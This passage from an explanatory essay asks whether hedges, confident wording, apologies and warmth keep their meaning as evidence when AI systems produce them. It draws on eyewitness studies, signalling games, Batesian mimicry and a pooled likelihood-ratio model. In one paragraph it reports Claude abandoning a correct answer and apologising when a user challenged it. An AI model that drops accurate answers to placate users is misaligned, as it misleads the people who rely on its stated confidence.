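# Do hedges, confidence, apologies and warmth lose their meaning when AI systems use them too?

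## What hedges, confidence, apologies and warmth tell us when people use them

Listeners can rarely check what a speaker knows or feels. A patient can't inspect a doctor's memory of medical school, and someone who receives an apology can't see whether the other person regrets anything. So people rely on how the message is worded. They take hedges, which are words or phrases that soften a claim, such as "I think" or "maybe", as a sign that the speaker may be wrong. They take flat, confident wording as a sign of knowledge, an apology as a sign of remorse, and warmth as a sign of goodwill. Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now produce all four, both in their own replies and in messages that people send under their own names. Whether the four still mean anything depends on why they meant something in the first place. The theory about that is fairly well developed, but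 the evidence is much patchier.

A *trust cue* is any feature of a message that a receiver treats as evidence of the sender's knowledge, honesty, remorse or goodwill. The *target quality* is the hidden fact that the receiver infers from the cue, such as the sender being right or being sorry. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the cue indicates the quality. It is how many times more often the cue appears when the quality is present than when it is absent.

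Suppose a friend often gives you directions. When she is right, she states the route flatly 80 per cent of the time and hedges the other 20. When she is wrong, she states it flatly 40 per cent of the time and hedges the other 60. Flat wording then has a likelihood ratio of 80/40, or 2, and a hedge has one of 20/60, or 1/3. To use the ratio, multiply:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

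If a speaker is right three times in four, the odds that her next answer is right are 3 to 1. If she hedges on 20 per cent of her right answers and 60 per cent of her wrong ones, a flat answer raises those odds to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent, and a hedged answer cuts them to 1 to 1. If she hedged equally often whether right or wrong, a hedge would leave the odds at 3 to 1, however thoughtful it sounded.

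*Cue validity* is how well a cue predicts the target quality. It depends on the likelihood ratio and on how common the quality is. *Cue use* is how much weight receivers give the cue, which can be more or less than its validity justifies. You might trust a friend's brother because he never hedges when he gives directions, even though he sounds just as sure when he is wrong, or you might ignore the friend's hedges even though they are quite informative.

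### What keeps a signal reliable

People who lack a quality, such as knowledge or remorse, often want the listener to believe they have it. For confidence or an apology to be good evidence of that quality, something has to stop people who lack it from showing the same cue.

A signal can deter fakers if it is harder for them to send than for people who send it honestly. The economist Michael Spence showed this for education in 1973. In his model, an employer can't tell apart two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. An amount of schooling y costs the first kind y but the second kind only y/2, because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose schooling reaches some bar y*, and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who reaches the bar nets 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if the bar is above 1, so he doesn't study. An abler worker nets 2 − y*/2,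 which is more than 1 if the bar is below 2, so she does. With any bar between 1 and 2, the diploma therefore separates the two kinds of worker, even if school taught them nothing useful.

A signal can also be reliable because it is physically linked to the quality it indicates, without any calculation by the sender. People pant after running up four flights of stairs, and would struggle not to. Hesitation in speech is partly this kind of signal, since slow recall causes pauses whether or not the speaker wants them.

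Shared interests can also keep people truthful. Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that require no sacrifice to send, bind nobody and can't be checked by a third party. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such talk can still inform, and that how much it informs depends on how far the two parties' wishes diverge. In their standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to act on the exact number, and the sender wants an action slightly higher. If there is no gap between their wishes, the sender can just report the number. If the gap is 0.05, the sender can credibly convey at most whether the number is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. Once the gap reaches 0.25, the sender can't credibly convey anything about the number. Whatever the gap, even if there is none, it is also possible that the sender says anything at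 all, the receiver ignores it, and neither has a reason to change.

Punishment also discourages people from misleading others. Saying "I'm certain" carries no immediate penalty, but a surgeon who says it and is wrong loses patients' trust, and a witness who lies under oath can go to prison. The threat of punishment only works if the listener sometimes finds out and the speaker is still around to be punished.

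Honest signals don't have to burden the sender, although a popular version of signalling theory holds that they do. That version comes from the biologist Amotz Zahavi, whose 1975 Handicap Principle explained the peacock's train as a burden that only a fit male could carry. A review, *The Handicap Principle*, describes it as the most popular explanation of honest signals in animals, and as erroneous. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) gives the mathematical reason. In a general class of signalling games, how much honest senders lose by signalling has no effect on whether honesty is stable. They can lose nothing, or even gain. Honesty depends on the trade-off that a would-be cheat faces. A child who tells her parents about a good grade loses nothing and enjoys it, and they have reason to believe her because the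 same announcement would work out worse for a child who had failed.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) supports this with a laboratory game in which 196 students in Budapest played senders and receivers. A computer secretly made each sender high or low quality. Every sender wanted a prize of 1,200 forints, and receivers earned money only by giving it to high-quality senders and refusing the others. Senders could choose between two arbitrary symbols. In the key condition, switching to the stronger symbol cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints and high-quality senders 200, so a low-quality sender who faked successfully still lost money. Signals were honest 71 per cent of the time in that condition, compared with 49 per cent when both symbols cost the same and 56 per cent when the stronger one cost everybody an extra 1,500. Whether honest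 senders paid 100 forints, paid nothing or received a bonus of 100 made no significant difference (60, 57 and 59 per cent). A sound incentive did not guarantee a clear signal, since receivers decided correctly only 58 per cent of the time even in the best condition.

In *When trusted signals collapse*, Stafford states that for a signal to survive, it has to be harder on fakers than on honest people. Punishment comes later, but it meets this condition as well as Spence's diplomas do because it falls mostly on liars.

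### Hedges

Human hedging stays honest partly because speakers can't fully control how unsure they sound. People judge their own memories largely by how easily those memories come to mind, and when they have to search hard for one, it shows in how they talk. Reputation also keeps hedging honest, because people stop consulting someone who hedges everything and stop believing someone who never hedges and is often wrong.

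The best measurements come from eyewitness research, because experimenters can check every statement against a film of the event. For *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2019) showed 22 students a one-minute film of a staged stabbing and then interviewed them. Each hedge in a statement went with about 47% lower odds that the statement was correct, or about 30% lower after the researchers adjusted for pauses, filler words and the witness's own confidence rating.

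A larger experiment, *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2022), found nearly the same effect. Across 5,918 statements from 56 witnesses, each hedge multiplied the odds that a statement was correct by 0.71, again after accounting for confidence and the other cues. About 74 per cent of the statements were correct overall, and one hedge lowers the chance for an average statement to about 67 per cent. A hedge is therefore informative, though less so than most people would guess. Half the witnesses wrote down their memories four times over the following two weeks. They hedged and paused less than the others, but hedges and pauses still helped distinguish wrong statements from correct ones. Hesitation sounds such as "uh" were slightly more common in correct statements, so not every sign of difficulty points to an error the way a hedge does.

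These witnesses were sincere and had nothing to gain from faking a hedge, so the numbers show how informative hedges are when people use them honestly.

Listeners are not very good at using such cues. *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners* reports that witnesses spoke faster and paused less when their statements were correct, yet people who heard the recordings judged accuracy only slightly better than chance. Those who didn't understand the language did about as well as those who did. Visible behaviour doesn't seem to help either. In *Non-verbal cues in eyewitness testimonies do not predict accuracy or credibility assessments*, it predicted neither whether witnesses were right nor whether observers found them credible.

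### Confident wording

Confidence has the strongest evidence of the four, under strict conditions. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) compares a laboratory study of 6,230 people with 348 real lineups run by the Houston police. When a witness picked out the suspect with high confidence, on a first test and from a fair lineup, the identification was right about 97 per cent of the time in both. The Houston figure is an estimate from a statistical model, since nobody knows for sure which suspects were guilty. Both figures assume that half the lineups contain the culprit, which gives a likelihood ratio of 97 to 3, or about 32. Wixted and Mickes estimate that only 35 per cent of the Houston lineups contained a guilty suspect. At that rate, with the same likelihood ratio, a confident identification would be right about 95 per cent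 of the time.

Bad viewing conditions weaken the cue less than one might expect, because people mostly seem to know when they had a poor view and to say so. In the laboratory study, accuracy at high confidence was still 89 per cent when the simulated distance was 210 feet, a likelihood ratio of about 8. Witnesses were highly confident less often at that distance, and high-confidence identifications of the suspect fell from over 400 at 10 feet to 33 at 210. In another experiment that Wixted and Mickes reanalysed, witnesses who could barely tell the culprit from a stranger were right only 63 per cent of the time when highly confident, a ratio of 1.7, but that result is based on just 19 identifications.

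This is close to what researchers call *calibration*, how well stated confidence matches the rate of being right. Calibration can worsen over time. In the two-week experiment by Gustafsson and colleagues, average confidence was 86 per cent for correct statements and 72 per cent for wrong ones. Among witnesses who had rehearsed their memories, confidence in wrong statements then rose by 6.5 points, while confidence in correct ones hardly changed. The witnesses were sincere, but retelling the story had made their errors feel familiar. In the lineup studies, witnesses also rated their confidence on a scale immediately after choosing, which is a clearer measure than the assured tone of someone who wants to win an argument.

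In everyday disagreements, many people go with whoever sounds surer. *Does interaction matter?* tested this rule on a visual task and found that following the more confident of two people worked as well as letting them talk it over when they were nearly equally reliable, but worse when they weren't. People who talked took into account how credible the other's confidence was. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* argues that the rule should matter most for judgements whose reasons are hard to put into words, because listeners then have to rely mostly on tone. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* found that other people's confidence swayed participants most when the participants were unsure themselves, even though they had no information about those people's accuracy.

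People can over-rely on confidence, but they can also make too little use of it. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 participants judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. The experimenters controlled how closely each adviser's confidence followed its accuracy, from a correlation of about 0.7 for one adviser to no relation for another. Participants adjusted to the different advisers, but they gave too much weight to their own judgements and fell well short of the accuracy that the advice made possible. The shortfall was especially large with the better advisers. Telling participants how good and how well calibrated each adviser was didn't fix it.

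### Apologies

An apology indicates regret and, more usefully for the person receiving it, an intention not to do it again. *Sorries seem to have the harder words* describes apologies as easy to make and easy to fake, but gives evidence that they work anyway. In one of its examples, participants did badly on a task because of a research assistant's mistakes. Those who got an apology felt better and were less aggressive towards her, even when she apologised in private and their bad evaluation stood.

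An apology is easy to fake unless something besides the words deters insincere people from making one. Admitting fault can do this because the speaker can't easily deny it later, which matters when an employer, a court or an angry family is involved. Compensation deters fakers more directly. *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation* argues that a bare "I'm sorry" isn't a costly signal, but that compensation can cancel whatever an exploiter stood to gain.

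An apology can separate sincere people from insincere ones even when both give up the same amount to make it, as in the evolutionary model of guilt in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*. Suppose each gives up 5 units to get back into a cooperative relationship, which then brings 1 unit a day. A sincere person recovers the 5 units within a week and profits from then on. Someone who means to cheat again tomorrow gains perhaps 2 units from the next offence and then has to give up another 5. The trade-off is the same as in the signalling games, except that the two people differ in what they gain rather than in what they give up.

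People seem to judge an apology partly by the offender's state of mind. In a simulated meeting between victims and offenders, *Sincerity Is in the Eye of the Beholder* found that the more participants believed the offender was suffering and taking responsibility, the more sincere they thought the apology was. Perceived empathy made no further difference. *Moral licensing, instrumental apology and insincerity aversion* cites an experiment by Fischbacher and Utikal in which an apology reduced punishment only when the harm might have been unintended, and backfired when the harm was clearly deliberate.

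These findings all concern how people use apologies to judge the apologiser. None compares the apology with the apologiser's actual remorse or later conduct, so they can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for "I'm sorry" like the one for an eyewitness's "I'm positive that's him".

### Warmth

Warmth indicates goodwill because it takes attention. Maynard (2026) points out in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that a person who shows real concern gives attention that could have gone elsewhere, and risks being disappointed or exploited. A con artist can do this for an afternoon, but keeping it up for years, with many people at once, is much harder.

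The evidence on validity is thinnest for warmth, because goodwill is harder to score than an answer about the colour of a coat in a film. The psychological work that Maynard cites shows that people judge a stranger's warmth before competence and give it great weight. This is again evidence that people use the cue, not that it is valid. People also watch for false warmth, especially from salespeople, but that doesn't show how often they detect it.

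### Maynard's honest non-signals

Maynard, who works on technology and society at Arizona State University, argued in January 2026 that AI systems show these features without the effort that made them informative in people. He calls them *honest non-signals*. They are honest because the AI system really is fluent and helpful, and its developers have trained it to be agreeable, but they are non-signals because they lack the meaning they would have in a person. A person usually needs some organised knowledge to talk fluently about a hard subject, while an AI system produces fluent sentences whether the content is right or wrong. It can also be warm to everyone with no extra effort. Maynard also holds that AI systems have nothing equivalent to the doubt that makes people hesitate. Researchers can still measure whether these systems' hedges track their accuracy.

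Mishra (2026), in *Honest Non-Signals*, extends the idea to apologies. He took a well-known illusion in which two equal circles look unequal, altered it so that one circle really was larger, and showed it to Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Claude correctly said that one was larger. When Mishra asked whether this wasn't just the illusion, Claude apologised and switched to the wrong answer. If a person backed down like that, it would suggest they were having second thoughts. Mishra interprets Claude's response as a learned pattern of apologising when challenged.

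One objection is that people could learn to give less weight to hedges, confidence, apologies and warmth from AI systems, as they have long done with other signals that take little effort to produce, such as advertising claims. Maynard answers that people discount advertising because they can see how little effort it takes and what the seller's motive is. A careful reply from an AI system looks as if it took effort, and the system has no commission to earn, though he concedes that the company behind it may well have a motive. The reply also addresses the reader's own question, which takes attention when a person does it, so it reads as a further sign of good faith.

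The description is persuasive, but it puts too much emphasis on the effort or risk behind a signal. Hedging never took people much effort, yet it carried information because they hedged more often when they were wrong. The signalling games above also show that a signal can be honest even if it takes no effort to send. An AI system's hedge or confident tone can therefore be informative, but it is worthless if it appears equally often with and without the quality it is supposed to indicate. Maynard gives good reasons to suspect that AI systems lack what usually supports these cues in people, such as a reputation at risk or attention spent, but he doesn't show that nothing else can take its place. How much meaning a cue loses also depends on how many such systems use it alongside people.

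He acknowledges that no one has tested the hypothesis directly. In the most striking result he cites, from a study of nearly 77,000 people, messages from AI systems changed attitudes more than human-written ones did. This fits his account, but the study measured short-term shifts on particular topics and did not test the hypothesis itself.

His other caveat concerns learning. Maynard builds on the theory of *epistemic vigilance*, set out by Dan Sperber and colleagues in 2010, which holds that people check what others tell them for reasons to doubt it, and provisionally accept it if they find none. Some of this vigilance evolved and would be slow to change, but much of it is learned. People learned to be suspicious of advertising over the twentieth century, and they may learn to read AI systems in the same way. Maynard expects conspicuous errors to help, but users never notice many of the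 errors AI systems make. Fluency is even harder to learn to discount, because experiments have found that fluent statements still seem truer after an explicit warning. He leaves open whether people can recalibrate, which depends partly on whether AI systems' output contains any cues to accuracy that users could learn.

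## How the share of imitators sets what a cue is worth

Harmless milk snakes have red, black and yellow bands much like those of venomous coral snakes, and predators that can't tell the two apart leave both alone. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, after Henry Walter Bates, who published his explanation of it in Amazonian butterflies in 1862. An *original*, which biologists call the model, is a sender whose cue arises from the target quality. A *mimic* is a sender that shows the cue whether or not it has the quality.

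The more milk snakes there are, the less reliably the bands indicate venom to a predator. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* describes this as mimics diluting the value of the signal. *Dilution* is the fall in a cue's validity when mimics start using it and receivers can't tell them from the originals. A confident tone can be diluted just as easily.

### The pooled likelihood ratio

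On a hypothetical forum about repairing household appliances, half the answers are right. People state 60 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones flatly, and hedge the rest. Flat wording therefore has a likelihood ratio of 6, and a flat answer has an 86 per cent chance of being right.

Now some members start pasting in answers from an AI system under their own names. These answers are also right half the time, but they are flat 90 per cent of the time whether right or wrong. (All these numbers are invented.)

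Let q be the share of messages that come from AI. Write h1 for the rate at which people show the cue when the quality is present and h0 for the rate when it is absent, and a1 and a0 for the same two rates in AI messages. If the quality is equally common in both sources, then a share q of the messages with the quality comes from AI, and so does a share q of the messages without it. The cue appears in (1 − q)h1 + q·a1 of the first group and (1 − q)h0 + q·a0 of the second. Dividing one by the other gives

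pooled likelihood ratio = [(1 − q)h1 + q·a1] / [(1 − q)h0 + q·a0]

For the forum, this ratio is (0.6 + 0.3q) / (0.1 + 0.8q), where q is the share of answers that AI writes. It falls from 6 with no AI to 3.5 when AI writes 10% of the answers, 2.0 at 30% and 1.5 at 50%.

The early part of that fall is surprisingly steep, and counting answers explains it. Take 1,000 answers at q = 0.1. People write 900 of them, and 45 of those are flat and wrong. The AI system writes only 100, but 45 of those are flat and wrong as well. So AI produces a tenth of the answers and half of the misleading confidence. The pooled ratio is an average of the two sources' own ratios, weighted by how many of the misleading cues each source contributes:

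pooled ratio = (1 − w)(h1/h0) + w(a1/a0), where w = q·a0 / [(1 − q)h0 + q·a0]

At q = 0.1, w is one half, and the average of 6 and 1 is 3.5.

The best cues lose the most value when AI imitates them. Suppose people were flat in only 1 per cent of their wrong answers, which would give flat wording a ratio of 60. If AI wrote the same tenth of answers, the ratio would fall to 6.4, because people would produce so few misleading cues that AI would account for nearly all of them.

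The damage also depends on how often AI shows the cue. The *mimic-to-model ratio* takes account of this, because it is the number of mimics showing a cue for each original showing it. If a is the rate at which AI shows the cue regardless of quality, and p is the share of people's messages that have the quality, then

mimic-to-model ratio = q·a / [(1 − q)·p·h1]

The ratio of mimics to originals counts only AI mimics. It leaves out people who are flat and wrong, who number one for every six originals. In the forum, the ratio is 1 to 3 when AI writes a tenth of the answers (q = 0.1) and 3 to 1 when it writes half (q = 0.5). An AI system that was flat only 10 per cent of the time would have to write half the answers to reach 1 to 3. The pooled ratio would then be 3.5, the same as when the more assertive system writes a tenth of the answers. For a cue that AI shows regardless of quality, what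 matters is the number of mimics per original, and AI's share of the text can be a poor guide to that number.

Hedged answers lose much less of their value as evidence. Their likelihood ratio starts at 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and rises only to 0.50 when AI writes half the answers.

| AI share of answers | Likelihood ratio of a flat answer | Chance it is right | Likelihood ratio of a hedged answer | Chance it is right |
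|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 86% | 0.44 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 78% | 0.45 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 67% | 0.47 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 51% | 0.72 | 42% |

This is because this AI system rarely hedges, so a hedged answer still probably comes from a person. Readers see fewer hedged answers, though, with 375 in every 1,000 at q = 0.5 compared with 650 before. Imitators most weaken the form of words they use most, so hedges lose this protection if the AI seldom gives flat answers. With the system that is flat only 10 per cent of the time, flat answers keep a ratio of 3.5 at q = 0.5, but the ratio for hedged answers moves to 0.72.

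### When the quality is not equally common

The formula assumes that AI answers are right as often as people's. If they aren't, AI's share of the right answers differs from its share of the wrong ones, so the calculation needs separate values of q for the numerator and denominator. The starting odds also change.

Suppose AI writes half the forum's answers and is right 80 per cent of the time, while people are still right half the time. Right answers now come mostly from AI (400 of 650) and wrong answers mostly from people (250 of 350). The ratio for flat wording rises from 1.5 to 2.4, and a flat answer is right 82 per cent of the time. The AI's tone still doesn't indicate which of its answers are right, so flat wording helps only because it suggests that the answer came from AI, which is right more often.

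If the AI system is right only 20 per cent of the time, the ratio drops to about 1.16 and a flat answer is right 38 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the forum's answers overall (35 per cent).

Milk snakes are the extreme case, since none of them is venomous. If AI answers never had the quality and made up half of all answers, the ratio in this example would be 0.95. The cue would count very slightly against the sender, because it would mainly indicate an imitator.

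### Information in bits, and Fallis on deepfakes

A likelihood ratio describes one cue at a time. A whole channel, including the messages where the cue is missing, can be described with the account of information in *Signals* by the philosopher Skyrms (2008), which measures how far a signal changes probabilities. Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*, explain it with the lanterns used in a Boston church steeple to signal to Paul Revere which way the British army was coming, one for land and two for sea. If both routes were equally likely beforehand, a single lantern doubled the probability of a land approach from 0.5 to 1. The base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the lantern carried 1 bit. A signal that changes no probabilities carries 0 bits. The information in the channel is the average of these values over all combinations of signal and state of the world, weighted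 by how often each combination occurs.

By this measure, an answer's wording in the all-human forum carries about 0.21 bits of information on whether the answer is right. That falls to 0.16 bits when AI writes a tenth of the answers, 0.09 at three tenths and 0.05 at half. The share of this information that comes from hedged answers rises from a third with no AI to nearly two thirds when AI writes half the answers.

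Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, uses Skyrms's account to argue that deepfakes, realistic videos made with machine learning, reduce the information that videos carry. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, explain the reasoning. A video carries the information that something happened if the video is more likely to exist when the thing happened than when it didn't, and the amount of information depends on the ratio of those two probabilities, which is the likelihood ratio. Deepfakes increase the second probability, because there can now be a video of a politician taking a bribe when no bribe took place. This can happen without any change in the genuine videos, just as coral snakes stay equally venomous when milk snakes arrive.

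To illustrate the loss, Atencia-Linares and Artiga suppose that a video of a politician committing a crime once had a 0.9 probability of being true and now has 0.5. How much the video is still worth as evidence depends on how likely the viewer thought the crime was beforehand. If the crime already seemed as likely as not, a video that leaves the probability at 0.5 is no evidence at all. If only one politician in a hundred commits such a crime, the likelihood ratio has fallen from about 900 to about 100, and the video is still very strong evidence. Video could lose that much and remain useful because it used to be so hard to fake. Hedges were never such strong evidence, even when sincere eyewitnesses used them.

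As Matthews and Kidd point out in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, someone who suspends judgement about every video avoids being fooled by fakes but also misses true beliefs. They also describe the philosopher Regina Rini's worry that an official caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a deepfake. Similarly, on the forum, when a plumber who really knows the answer says so plainly, her statement now carries a quarter of the evidential weight it used to. She can't regain that weight by changing her wording if the AI system can use the same words.

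Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in video but deny that the threat is serious. One of their arguments is that fakes will stay fairly rare, because senders and viewers often share an interest in accurate pictures, institutions such as newspapers punish fakers, and faking takes more work than filming. They pointed out in 2022 that a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing skill and plenty of footage of the target. AI systems can now generate a convincing clip from a typed description, so the point about work is much weaker now. They also concede that photographs and videos could become ineffective if faking became as easy as honesty. With AI systems, imitating warmth or confidence in writing already takes less work than expressing it sincerely.

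They also argue that mimics limit their own spread. A fake is useful only while people believe the real signal, so if fakes became too common, they would stop working and disappear. This makes sense for milk snakes, which predators eat once the bands stop deterring them. It is less convincing for an AI system's tone, which can persist without fooling anyone. If readers start ignoring the system's confidence, it will still sound confident until its developers train it to do something else.

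The paper's best argument is that viewers can go on trusting video even when fakes outnumber genuine recordings, provided most of the fakes are funny cat videos, because a false belief about a cat does little harm. Whether a diluted cue is still worth following therefore depends on the receiver's stakes as well as on the likelihood ratio.

### When a diluted cue is still worth following

Suppose that trusting a right answer gains the reader G and trusting a wrong one loses C, both compared with ignoring the answer. Trust pays on average when the chance that the answer is right, times G, exceeds the chance that it is wrong, times C. Rearranging gives

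trust when: prior odds × likelihood ratio > C / G

This is the basic rule of signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for choosing between things that look alike. Lynn (2005) applies the theory to predators that can't tell whether a prey animal is an original or a mimic.

Suppose a reader has a broken dishwasher. A right answer saves her a £100 repair visit, and a wrong one causes £300 of damage, so C/G is 3. With even prior odds, she should follow a flat answer as long as the pooled ratio is above 3. In the forum example, that ratio falls to 3 when AI writes one answer in seven. Above that share, she does better to ignore both flat and hedged answers, so the cue is useless to her.

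For someone trying to get a stain out of a tablecloth, a right answer might save £10 and a wrong one cost £12. C/G is then 1.2, and flat wording is worth following until AI writes about 73 per cent of the answers. Flat wording can therefore be useless for one question and useful for another on the same forum, with the same mixture of people and AI.

The dishwasher owner loses most of the benefit well before the cut-off. When people write all the answers, following only the flat ones gains her an average of £15 per answer read. At q = 0.1 the gain falls to £4.50, a loss of 70 per cent, although the channel still carries about three quarters as many bits of information. A modest loss of information can greatly reduce the benefit when the receiver was only just justified in trusting the cue.

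Her prior odds and her other options also matter. If three quarters of the answers were right in both sources, she could follow flat answers at any AI share short of 100 per cent, though the benefit would shrink steadily towards zero. Because G is what she gains compared with not trusting, a right answer from the forum saves her less if she has the manual in a drawer, and she should demand better evidence. *Calculated risk-taking by predators as a factor in Batesian mimicry* (Dill, 1975) applies the same idea in a simulation of predators, which take fewer risks on suspicious prey when there is plenty of other food. Real predators also seem to respond to uncertainty about mimics. In *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, birds most often tasted and then rejected prey when 40 or 60 per cent of the prey were mimics.

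When mistakes do little harm, a cue can become useless because the receiver trusts everything. Suppose C/G is 0.5. With no AI, the reader should follow flat answers and ignore hedged ones, whose odds of being right are only 0.44. Once AI writes more than half the answers, the odds for a hedged answer pass 0.5, and the reader should follow every answer whatever its tone. Atencia-Linares and Artiga give an example from nature, flowers that look as if they offer pollen but have none. If a pollinator loses very little from a wasted visit and a lot from missing a full flower, it can be better off visiting them all.

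This qualifies their defence of video. They show that people may reasonably keep using a channel full of fakes, but that doesn't mean the cue still separates true from false. People may trust the channel simply because being wrong doesn't matter much.

### What receivers know about the source

All of these calculations assume that readers can't tell which answers come from AI. If the forum labels every AI answer correctly, a reader can use a likelihood ratio of 6 for people's flat wording and 1 for the AI system's. In principle, the AI system's answers then don't change what a person's confidence is worth, even if the system writes 99 per cent of the answers.

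Even with labels, someone who reads flat AI answers all day, many of them wrong, might get into the habit of ignoring a flat tone from anyone. That would be *discounting* (giving a cue less weight than before), even though people's cues would be as valid as ever. The dishwasher owner would needlessly give up £15 per human answer. The opposite mistake is to treat the AI system's confidence like a person's, and believe that an answer has an 86 per cent chance of being right when the true chance is 50 per cent. Maynard worries about this mistake, and a label doesn't prevent it unless the reader knows what the label implies about tone.

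Dilution has its full effect when AI text goes out under a person's name, as it does in the forum and when someone has an AI system write an apology, a thank-you note or a cover letter. For an apology, the target quality is the sender's remorse, not the AI system's own state. Assuming that this quality is equally common in both sources therefore means assuming that people who are sorry and people who aren't use AI equally often.

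People who are sorry and people who aren't may well use AI at different rates. With the same four rates as before, suppose the cue is an apology that spells out exactly what the sender did wrong, half of all senders are sorry, and half of all apologies come from AI. If both groups use AI equally, the pooled ratio is still 1.5. If 30 per cent of sorry people use it and 70 per cent of the others do, the ratio falls to 1.05, and a detailed apology is almost no evidence that the sender is sorry. If those two figures are reversed, because conscientious people want help finding the right words, the ratio is 2.4. How much meaning apologies lose therefore depends on who uses AI to write them as well as on how many it writes.

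An AI system may also show a cue more often when the quality is present, so that a1 is higher than a0. The system's ratio in the weighted average is then above 1. If the forum's system stated 90 per cent of its right answers flatly and 15 per cent of its wrong ones, its ratio would be 6, the same as people's, and readers would lose nothing at any value of q, with or without labels. If it stated 90 per cent of its right answers and 45 per cent of its wrong ones flatly, its ratio would be 2, and the pooled ratio at q = 0.5 would be about 2.7. As long as the quality is equally common in both sources, the pooled ratio lies between the two separate ones. A system that shows the cue only slightly more often when the quality is present therefore doesn't help much. With 90 per cent against 80, the pooled ratio at q = 0.5 is only 1.7. A system whose confidence tracked its accuracy better than people's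 does would improve the cue for everyone.

### When people game a cue because it works

In the forum, q was a fixed number. In reality, people gain more from a cue when receivers trust it, so trust gives them more reason to use AI for their messages. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this kind of feedback. In its model, senders differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can do more than that to impress. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, what senders do reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

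A related paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), gives a simple version in which the receiver sees only

x = η + mβγ

Here η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, β is the weight the receiver gives to x, and m is how easy x is to manipulate. For a search engine, η could be how relevant a website is and γ how good its owner is at search engine optimisation. A site that scores 10 may be a relevant site whose owner does little optimisation or a mediocre site whose owner does a lot, and the search engine can't distinguish between the two.

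Suppose relevance and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and m is 1. Relevance then accounts for 1/(1 + β²) of the variation in x, which is half when β = 1. If a search engine keeps re-estimating how much weight to give x while owners keep reacting, β settles where it equals that share, at about 0.68. If manipulation becomes three times as easy, β settles at about 0.40. AI writing tools plausibly have this effect on a warm or confident style, because they make it easier to produce more of it.

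Frankel and Kartik show that the search engine can do better by giving x less weight than the data seem to justify. The lower weight gives owners less reason to game the ranking, so x becomes more informative. In this example the best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the average squared error by roughly 9 per cent compared with 0.68. But the receiver has to be big enough for senders to react to it, and has to keep to the lower weight even though the data would always support a higher one. Google might manage that, but one person reading email can't, because her scepticism has no effect on how other people write.

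*Muddled Information* shows that when more observers can see people's actions, the existing observers may learn less from them. For example, a warm note to a friend is better evidence of goodwill than the same words in a public reference that ten employers will read.

Cheating does not always destroy information in these models. If honest senders find a higher signal easier to produce than fakers do, as in Spence's education example, the receiver can still tell them apart even when everyone exaggerates. Information also survives if everyone exaggerates by the same amount, because a receiver who knows the amount can subtract it. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) finds that senders distort in proportion to their ability to distort, so people with equal ability add the same amount. If giving everyone the same writing tool made their ability to game signals roughly equal, AI might eventually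 solve the problem it creates.

Whether warmth in an email still tells readers something about the writer depends on how people use AI. If an AI system makes every email warmer by the same amount, the friendliest writers still sound friendliest and readers can adjust for the shift. If it replaces each draft with its own equally warm text, readers can no longer recover the differences between writers. The pooled formula describes the second case, which is why its ratio goes to 1 when AI writes everything.

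Making a cue harder to fake can also lead to more faking. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that this can happen with a metric when rewards depend on the quality it seems to reveal. People trust the improved metric more, so gaming it successfully brings a larger reward. The effect doesn't arise when the metric only ranks people for a fixed number of places.

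The best real-world evidence among these studies goes against the simplest version of the muddling account. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test, either as a low-stakes check on their school or as the entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider under high stakes, which fits with wealthier families paying for preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores were better than the low-stakes scores at predicting how students did at university.

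This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Frankel and Kartik's basic receiver cares only about the natural action, whereas universities care about how students will perform. Whatever helps a student prepare for an exam may also help with a degree. Gaming does less harm when people who are better at it also tend to have more of the quality the receiver wants. That is easier to believe when gaming means months of studying than when it means asking an AI system to make an email sound sorry.

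## What experiments on animal mimicry show about the ratio

Batesian mimicry works largely because predators learn. In *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis*, lizards ate fewer ants of an edible species after experience with the unpalatable ants it resembles.

The threshold formula in the previous section predicts that such predators will leave prey with warning colours alone while enough of it is harmful, and start eating it once mimics pass a certain share. That share should be higher when the originals are nastier or when other food is easy to find. Biologists have tested these predictions mainly on birds, often with mealworms as the prey.

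### How many mimics a warning can bear

In 1960 the biologist Jane Van Zandt Brower gave starlings bitter mealworms and harmless mimics that looked the same. When 10, 30 or 60 per cent of the mealworms were mimics, the birds rejected about 80 per cent of the mimics. Two birds that received 90 per cent mimics rejected only 17 per cent of them.

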